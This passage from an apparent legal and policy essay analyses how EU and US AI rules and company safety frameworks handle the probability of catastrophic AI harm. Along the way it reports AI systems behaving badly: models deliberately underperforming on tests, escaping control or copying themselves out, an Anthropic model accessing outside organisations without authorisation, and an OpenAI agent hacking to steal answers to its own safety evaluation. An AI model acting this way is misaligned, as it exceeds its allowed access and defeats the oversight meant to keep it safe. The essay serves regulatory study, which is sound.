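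However, the estimate can be a single label such as "moderate", which can hide the probability. The grid attack in scenario A and the biological release in scenario B might both be "moderate", one because it is fairly likely and the other because it would kill 10,000 people. A matrix with separate entries for probability and severity is more informative, but its lowest band can still group very different probabilities. If that band is "less than 1 in 10,000 a year", it includes both the biological release and the one-in-a-billion escape, although the release is 10,000 times more likely.

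How much to trust a low figure depends partly on the quality of the testing. Testers must try to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the attackers in the relevant scenario could, and reduce the chance that the model deceives them by deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part. If a company cannot find qualified ones, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

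In one recital, signatories also recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A quick test that suggests a probability of 1 in 100,000 does not conclusively rule it out. But another recital allows the depth of scrutiny to vary with the size of the risk, so a provider does not have to examine every remote possibility as closely as the most serious one.

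The Code comes closest to a de minimis rule in its provisions for comparing a new model with an older one that the provider has already found safe. If the new model is slightly more capable but the difference causes "no material increase in the systemic risk", the provider can disregard the difference and may qualify for lighter duties, such as not having to use outside evaluators. This rule applies to small increases in risk and does not make a small absolute risk irrelevant.

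### Deciding what is acceptable

The provider sets acceptance criteria, its rules for deciding whether a risk is low enough. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do. A tier might begin when a model can guide someone with basic biology training through making a dangerous pathogen. At least one tier must be one that the current model has not reached, so that the provider plans for more capable models before it builds them.

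Basing tiers on capabilities makes probability less important. A model that can guide someone in making a pathogen reaches a tier defined by that capability, even if only one user in ten million would ever try. The provider must then apply the safeguards that its framework attaches to that tier. The provider may also include risk estimates in a tier's definition, but the definition must include capability. For systemic risks other than the four that the Code specifies, a provider can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, and these could include a maximum yearly probability.

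The Code does not define "acceptable", but the provider must justify why its criteria make each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Unlike the negligence standard behind SB 1047's "unreasonable risk", these provisions do not mention weighing the benefits of releasing the model against the danger. A recital encourages safeguards that preserve useful abilities, such as help with medical research, but it concerns how a provider reduces a risk rather than how much risk it can accept.

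#### The safety margin

The provider's safety margin must allow for safeguards failing, for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, and for errors in the assessment itself. One way to estimate the size of those errors is to look at how accurate similar past assessments were.

Suppose a provider accepts at most a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack, and its earlier estimates have sometimes been too low by a factor of ten. If it applies a tenfold margin to allow for that error, its estimate for a new model can be no higher than 1 in 200,000. The biological release in scenario B, at 1 in 100,000, would meet the provider's limit without the margin but not with it. These figures are invented, and the Code does not set the limit or the size of the margin.

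A safety margin makes very low estimates less decisive. A provider that estimates a risk at 1 in a billion but could easily be wrong by a factor of 100,000 should treat it more like a risk of 1 in 10,000.

#### Whether to proceed

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must make them acceptable, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access, delaying release or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

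This resembles SB 1047's release ban more than SB 53's disclosure duties, but the provider writes the criteria that trigger it. The check is a report that the provider must normally give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. A provider that accepts a 1-in-100,000 risk because its filters work would therefore have to explain how the estimate would change if they stopped working.

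### Precaution and the limits of speculation

EU law also has a general precautionary principle, which allows public authorities to act against a possible serious harm before they have conclusive scientific evidence. The leading example is a dispute over animal feed.

In December 1998, EU ministers, meeting as the Council, withdrew permission to use four antibiotics as growth promoters for farm animals. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to the drug and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, and that related antibiotics might then stop working in human medicine. Nobody had good figures for how often this would happen, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it.

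Pfizer challenged the withdrawal and lost. In 2002, the Court of First Instance held in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99) that the Council did not have to prove that the danger was real or wait for people to fall ill. According to *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana 2002), the Court gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible. The Council could depart from the committee's conclusion, but it needed scientific reasons of at least the same quality as the committee's.

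The Court also set limits on precaution. An authority cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rests on conjecture without scientific support. It also cannot demand zero risk, because nobody can prove that an antibiotic in animal feed will never cause harm. Precaution applies where a danger has some scientific support but has not been fully proven.

These limits mostly concern evidence, and the Court did not set a minimum probability. A 1-in-100,000 risk can justify action if tests and expert analysis support it. Even a scenario in which a model destroys humanity cannot justify action without scientific support for some part of the route to that outcome.

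In *Pfizer*, the Court still expected the authorities to decide how probable and how serious a harm must be before it becomes unacceptable, and it referred to a "critical probability threshold". The authorities could consider severity, irreversibility and delayed effects when setting that threshold, so EU law permits one that falls as the possible harm grows. It also permits a fairly high threshold, because the Court gave the authorities broad discretion.

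Segnana approves of leaving that choice to political bodies, since scientists can describe a risk but have no democratic mandate to decide whether society should bear it. The Code fits this idea awkwardly because the AI Act's legislators chose no threshold and, under the Code, companies propose one, though they have neither a democratic mandate nor a scientific committee's independence.

#### What precaution can do under the AI Act

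*Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (Leonelli, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: whether a hazard exists, how large the exposure and risk are, and which result to accept when different methods give different results. All three arise with AI models. Testers may not know whether a model can design a pathogen, how many users would try to make it do so, or which of two conflicting tests to believe. A provider that only estimates how many users would try has not dealt with the uncertainty that precaution is meant to address.

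*Pfizer* concerns what public authorities may do, so it does not directly impose a duty on a company. Under the AI Act, it would mainly support the Commission if the Commission ordered a provider to reduce a danger whose probability nobody could measure well. The provider could challenge the order as speculative, but pointing to the absence of proof would not be enough.

Citizens who think the Commission is doing too little about the risk of a catastrophe would have a harder case. Leonelli argues that when people challenge regulatory decisions as not protective enough, the EU's courts have looked to quantitative thresholds and avoided the political question of which uncertain risks are worth taking. The AI Act sets no such threshold for systemic risk.

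The Code has its own recital on the precautionary principle, in which signatories recognise the principle's "important role", particularly where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. Under the recital, providers should therefore take account of trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. If a model's ability in virology has doubled with each version, the provider should consider what the next version might do.

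The recital is a modest form of precaution. It can bring a risk into the assessment before the evidence is complete, but it does not lower the level of risk a provider can accept. The safety margin has more practical effect because it applies to every acceptance decision and requires the provider to allow for what it does not know.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers under Article 101 of the Act, demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92 and order corrective measures under Article 93 (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute,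 *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Staffing may limit how closely the Commission can examine providers' estimates. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the enforcement powers began. The chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. It also removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU, so the Code's detailed steps remain voluntary.

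The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

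The first real test of these powers has come from two incidents in the summer, OpenAI's Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office questioned both companies after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

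Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model that misbehaved during internal testing. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks from the development of a model that the company later releases.

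*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month. No decision has yet settled how likely a harm must be to count as a systemic risk. These cases may not settle it either, because the incidents have already happened and the Commission could focus on whether the companies' security was adequate.

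Past incidents should still affect estimates of future harm. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss can require a provider to review its framework and update its report on the model. Signatories must normally report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage, within five days of learning that their model was involved. If the cause is uncertain, they must report once they suspect the model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood". This likelihood element concerns whether the model caused a past breach, not whether a catastrophe will follow.

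### How the three scenarios would fare

The table assumes that each harm would occur in the EU or spread there, since Article 55 concerns risks at Union level. As before, the probabilities are those that remain after safeguards.

| Scenario | Must the provider assess this type of risk? | Is the remaining risk acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| A: grid attack, 1 in 200 a year | Yes, as cyber offence and possibly loss of control | Probably not |
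| B: biological release, 1 in 100,000 a year | Yes, as a biological risk | Possibly for a well-guarded hosted model; probably not for a downloadable one |
| C: escape, 1 in 1 billion a year | Yes, as loss of control | Probably, if good tests support the estimate |

The provider would struggle to justify accepting the risk of the grid attack. A 1-in-200 chance each year of $2 billion in damage leaves little room for a safety margin, and a model that can attack a power grid on its own has probably reached a high tier for cyber capabilities. The provider would need to restrict the model's access to outside networks, improve its safeguards or delay release. If it accepted the risk anyway, the Commission would have good grounds to intervene.

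In the biological release scenario, a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon would reach any sensible tier for that risk, so the provider must have strong safeguards even though the chance of an attack without them is 1 in 1,000 a year. If safeguards reduce that chance to 1 in 100,000, whether it is acceptable depends on the provider's criteria and safety margin. The Code also requires safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them, taking account of how the provider distributes the model. A downloadable version would probably fail this requirement unless its safeguards were much harder to remove than those of current open models.

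The provider cannot omit loss of control, but it may not have to analyse the death of everyone on Earth as a separate scenario. If careful tests show that the model cannot evade its controls, the model has not reached the relevant tier and the provider can accept the remaining risk. The expected loss of eight deaths a year does not change this, because the Code never requires a provider to rank risks by multiplying probability and severity. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission could not order the model's withdrawal based only on an invented one-in-a-billion figure. It could act if the model had escaped a test environment, even if nobody could calculate the chance of a worse escape.

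## Who turns the words into thresholds, and who checks them

California's SB 53 lets the developer, rather than a state official, decide how likely a catastrophe must be before action is required, and then holds the developer to what it has written. The EU's Code of Practice similarly lets providers write their own acceptance criteria.

### How a company's threshold becomes enforceable

SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, requires developers to write a frontier AI framework describing how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds can have several tiers. If a developer fails to comply with its own framework, the Attorney General can sue it for a civil penalty.

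Suppose a company's framework promises extra security for any model that can guide a biology undergraduate through making a pathogen. The company chose that threshold itself, to apply a vague phrase in the statute. If a model crosses the threshold and the company skips the extra security, the state can go to court and has to prove only that the company broke its own rule, not that an attack was foreseeable or material.

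Companies were writing such documents before any law required them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The weakness is that a company can choose an undemanding threshold, or loosen one that has become inconvenient. SB 53 requires the company to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but no official can reject the justification.

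The statute sets one limit on the thresholds, which must identify capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk" as the Act defines it. If a company's only threshold were the ability to cause human extinction, it would not cover an attack that killed 60 people, and the state could argue that the company's framework did not comply.

No California agency is responsible for making the likelihood element more precise. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, can designate equivalent federal reporting standards by regulation. From January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Catastrophic risk" is not on that list. Ziosi counts the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make. That choice probably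 matters most for the likelihood element, because a state that expects detail can at least see what likelihood threshold each company has set.

### What triggers the companies' safeguards

Most developers set their thresholds by what a model can do, so they don't have to estimate how often anyone would use it to cause a disaster. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the testing organisation METR, compares twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared components.

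The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Once a model crosses it, the policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This likelihood standard has no number, and it can be read in relative or absolute terms. If a model raises the chance of an attack from one in a billion to one in ten million, the attack is a hundred times more likely, but the absolute increase is tiny.

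Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. If the industry's overall risk is high, the company can rely partly on a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its own models add relatively little to the dangers rival models already pose. When that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must both approve. SB 53's definition, by contrast, concerns whether a model will materially contribute to the harm, so a risk can still fall under the statute even if a rival model is equally dangerous.

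The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of capability. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI considers a category of risk only if it is "plausible", which requires an identifiable causal path to the harm. That condition excludes pure speculation but sets no minimum probability, so a one-in-a-billion harm with a clear causal path could pass. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

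Google DeepMind comes closest to using expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels", several of which depend on whether the model's help would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". On a literal reading, a small chance of an enormous catastrophe could meet that threshold. However, the framework does not include a calculation of expected harm. The company tests for capabilities and then decides whether a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, shows that the remaining risk is acceptable.

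Meta's July 2025 framework starts from scenarios that could lead to a catastrophe and grades a model by how much it would help someone carry one out. If the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, Meta stops development. If the model gives significant help but would not enable the whole scenario, Meta withholds it until safeguards reduce the risk to a "moderate" level.

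xAI's August 2025 framework contains actual figures. To release a system, xAI requires it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. This is the probability of a bad answer, which is very different from the probability of a catastrophe. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-20 chance of success, a person who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer might be useless to an attacker, or it might be the missing step, and the figure alone does not distinguish between them.

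| Developer and version | Trigger | Residual risk it accepts | Words for likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability, or the pace of AI progress | Risk it considers justified by the benefits | "Significantly more likely", "plausible" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability | What remains once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | "Plausible" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Capability, partly judged by expected harm | What a safety case shows to be acceptable | "Additional expected harm" |
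| Meta, July 2025 | Scenario | "Moderate" | "Plausible", "uniquely enable" |
| xAI, August 2025 | Test results | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | A number, for answers only |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares all five companies' 2025 policies with the requirements of the EU code. Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules because of its models' breakout and the Hugging Face hack.

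None of the five sets a maximum yearly probability of mass deaths. The 1-in-100,000 figure for the biological release in scenario B is therefore almost irrelevant at the first stage. A model that gives expert help with a biological weapon would cross the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind even if hardly anyone would ever misuse it. The probability matters later, when the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A model that shows no sign of being able to evade control, as in scenario C, would probably not cross any capability threshold.

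#### Harms between the statute's threshold and the company's

The companies' severity thresholds are often much higher than California's. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The $2 billion grid attack in scenario A would be well above SB 53's threshold but far below OpenAI's. A test designed to detect the capability to cause the larger harm may also detect the capability to cause the smaller one, but a company cannot assume it will.

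Anthropic explains in a footnote to its policy that "catastrophic risk" there refers to the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and does not follow any statutory definition. The company addresses SB 53 in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as covering cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with tiers of capability for each.

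The separation affects enforcement because the duty to comply applies most clearly to the compliance framework, the document Anthropic has published to satisfy SB 53. The Attorney General might argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is also a "frontier AI framework", since the Act defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Even if that argument failed, the ban on materially false statements covers what a developer tells the public about catastrophic risk in any document.

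### What a "very low" risk amounts to

Companies usually state their conclusions about risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the finding concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and was meant to extend to some later models.

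A rating like this comes from a chain of argument. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) starts with experience of earlier models, the incentives that training creates and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model by accident. It then discusses tests of the models' behaviour. Each piece of evidence lowers the estimated likelihood of sabotage, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate by how much.

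The words can cover a wide range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Most readers would put a "very low" risk of catastrophe well below those levels, but one reader may think of 1 in 100 and another of 1 in a million. "Low risk" is also ambiguous because it can mean either a low probability or a low product of probability and harm.

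If "material" in SB 53 only means more than trivial, a company that publicly calls a risk very low but "not fully negligible" comes close to conceding that the risk is material. If materiality depends on both probability and size, a small chance of global catastrophe would probably qualify too, provided the evidence for it is real. The company's best argument is that it was using the words for a different purpose. The pilot report concerned actions that contribute to some later catastrophe, which is a looser connection than the single incident that SB 53 requires.

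The label can also change within months. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers who saw "very low" in the spring could not have known how much evidence would change the rating.

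The same report disclosed a fault in the company's safeguards. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations, and it revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. For a sense of scale, scenario B has a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 without safeguards and 1 in 100,000 with them. If the safeguards failed completely for eleven months, the risk for that year would be about 1 in 1,090. Anthropic's gap may have been much narrower than that, but a company can't reliably estimate residual risk without knowing whether its safeguards are working.

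### Estimating the risk as a number

Some researchers have tried to replace the words with figures, mostly by asking experts. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell to 0.4% if there were also strong safeguards on models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

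These figures are much higher than the 1 in 100,000 in scenario B, but they cover all attackers and all models worldwide. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points, or about 1 in 83 a year. If a dozen equally capable models contributed equally to that increase, each would account for 1 in 1,000. A developer using the survey would have to justify how it divided the increase among models, and the survey gives no basis for doing so.

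The experts also misjudged the pace of AI. The median expert expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but testing in 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so. The experts may be wrong about AI's consequences too, though misjudging the pace does not discredit their estimates of the epidemic risk, which depend on other knowledge.

A second approach breaks a catastrophe into steps. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray and colleagues showed experts which problems from a hacking benchmark a model could solve and asked how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a step of a cyberattack. Barrett and colleagues extended the method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Human experts and language models simulating experts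 estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The researchers combined these estimates by running many random simulations. In the results, AI generally made attacks more effective, for reasons that varied by kind of attack.

Breaking the problem up makes each judgement easier to criticise. It also shows how quickly uncertainty accumulates. Suppose a risk is the product of five quantities, each of which could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about

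3^√5 ≈ 12.

If all five errors are in the same direction, the combined error is a factor of 3^5, or 243. The true risk could then be about 1 in 400 when the estimate is 1 in 100,000. For the one-in-a-billion escape in scenario C, where nobody has observed most of the steps, an error of only a factor of three per step would be optimistic.

Forecasters disagree most about the most extreme outcomes. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%, even after months of discussion. Both figures are far above one in a billion, though neither comes from a model's test results. A developer that publishes a far lower probability for its own model should explain why these forecasts do not apply, which it may be able to do if its model lacks the necessary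 abilities.

Such numbers are probably most useful for comparisons. A survey cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 90,000 from one of 1 in 110,000, so it cannot decide a case close to a numerical cut-off. But it can reasonably support the view that screening DNA orders would reduce a particular risk severalfold.

### What state officials can check

In California the main check is a lawsuit by the Attorney General, who is the only one who can sue for penalties. A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it does not publish a required document, follow its own framework or report an incident, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. The Act also bans smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large developers.

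The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, with revenue of $500 million, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The Act does not explain how to count violations. If a company released three models without safeguards that its framework required, the state could argue for three violations, and perhaps for more if the failure lasted for months. A company may worry more about bad publicity and losing customers than about the fine.

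The good-faith defence covers only statements, so it does not protect a developer that broke its framework by honest mistake. Suppose a company sincerely believes that a model falls below its threshold, publishes that belief and releases the model without extra safeguards. If the belief was reasonable but wrong, the company has a defence for the statement but may have none for the missing safeguards, unless the framework makes the duty depend on the company's own determination. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to write "if we determine that a model has the capability" rather than "if a model has the capability".

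Officials also depend heavily on what the company gives them. A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the redacted information for five years. The summaries of internal-use risks sent to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public-records requests. SB 53 gives neither that office nor the Attorney General a routine power to inspect a model. Ziosi concludes that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

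New York's amended RAISE Act goes further on administration by creating an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The Attorney General brings the cases, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office cannot rewrite the statutory phrase "foreseeable and material risk", but it might be able to specify what a developer has to submit. A rule requiring each assessment to state a time period, a probability range and the assumed safeguards would resolve many of the ambiguities in a word like "low". Companies could challenge such a rule as going beyond the Act, particularly if it in effect set a new numerical threshold.

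From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. How much this helps with unlikely catastrophes depends on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only checks whether the company followed its framework takes the thresholds as given, so a company with a lax threshold can pass. An auditor who examines the reasoning behind an assessment can ask why the company thinks an escape is a one-in-a-billion event. The second kind of audit needs people who understand both the models and the limits of the tests, and few of them work outside the companies.

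### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

A voluntary arrangement provides an early example of the more demanding kind of check. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version.

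The August report raised a harder question about a numerical threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, one way to cross the threshold for automated research is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so models that would normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure would have to improve 81-fold.

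*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. In the public version, the company stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

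METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are consistent because a model should cross a warning threshold before it becomes dangerous.

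METR published its own estimate on the same day. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. As Brinsa reports, they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main statistical analysis gave a ratio of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other plausible assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The team attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

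With a range like that, measurement alone cannot show whether the company is above or below two, so the outcome depends on a rule for handling doubt. A company that acts only when a doubling is more likely than not will act later than one that acts when a doubling is plausible. Even capability thresholds, which appear to do without probabilities, raise the question of how sure the company must be that the model is below the threshold when tests are inconclusive.

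Opinions differed on whether the threshold had been met. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that it already looked crossed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic had by then told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company accepted that it had met it, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

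METR had unusually good access. From 12 August to 29 October it received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, though Anthropic could decline individual requests and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from the public version more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers still have to rely on its judgement, which METR itself regretted.

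Review terms varied even for the same August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto can influence what a reviewer writes even if the company never uses it, and a state that relied on such reviews would want to remove it.

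Anthropic's policy requires the company to commission a full external review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receive a nearly unredacted report and be free to publish criticism. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and can amend it, whereas Illinois's audits will be compulsory.

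METR's work improved the public's knowledge of one threshold but did not make the overall risk easier to quantify. A regulator reading only the public report would have missed the difference METR exposed between "not yet" and "plausibly already". If a similar difference arose over a statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53, the dispute would probably be about whether the public wording was materially misleading or a reasonable summary of an uncertain estimate.

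### The first disputes over compliance

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had classed the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this classification required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

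OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to its safety report for the model, where it had written that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. According to OpenAI's tests and internal experts, the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

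The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

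The dispute was over the meaning of OpenAI's own text and who bears the risk of an inconclusive test. Nobody had to discuss whether a cyberattack was "foreseeable and material". A court might be reluctant to let a company escape a promise by calling its own drafting unclear, but it might also hesitate to impose a penalty where the rule could fairly be read two ways. As for inconclusive tests, a finding that a model "did not demonstrate" an ability is weaker than a finding that it "does not have" it. Poor tests favour release if a framework requires safeguards only after a model has demonstrated an ability, but they favour caution if it requires safeguards unless the company can rule the ability out.

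OpenAI's safety report would matter in a lawsuit because it set out the company's interpretation publicly. This would help OpenAI against a charge of making misleading statements, where the good-faith defence is available. It would help less against a charge of breaking the framework, because it is not clear that a company can amend its framework through a remark in another document.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 since then. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the Act only requires a company to adopt a plan of its own choosing, follow it and be honest about it.

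The Hugging Face hack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, as Pho reports, but attorneys general from several states still wrote to OpenAI about it on 4 August. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) describes an intrusion lasting several days in which OpenAI's agent carried out more than 17,000 actions to steal the answers to its own safety evaluation. State attorneys general can therefore press a company for explanations even when no frontier statute requires it to report.

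OpenAI then proposed widening SB 53, Constantin reports, to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That duty would not depend on 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or on any estimate of how likely a catastrophe was. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) gives the governor's deadline for signing the year's bills as 30 September, so any amendment Newsom had not signed by then will have to wait for a later session.

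## Deciding whether a harm is too unlikely to count

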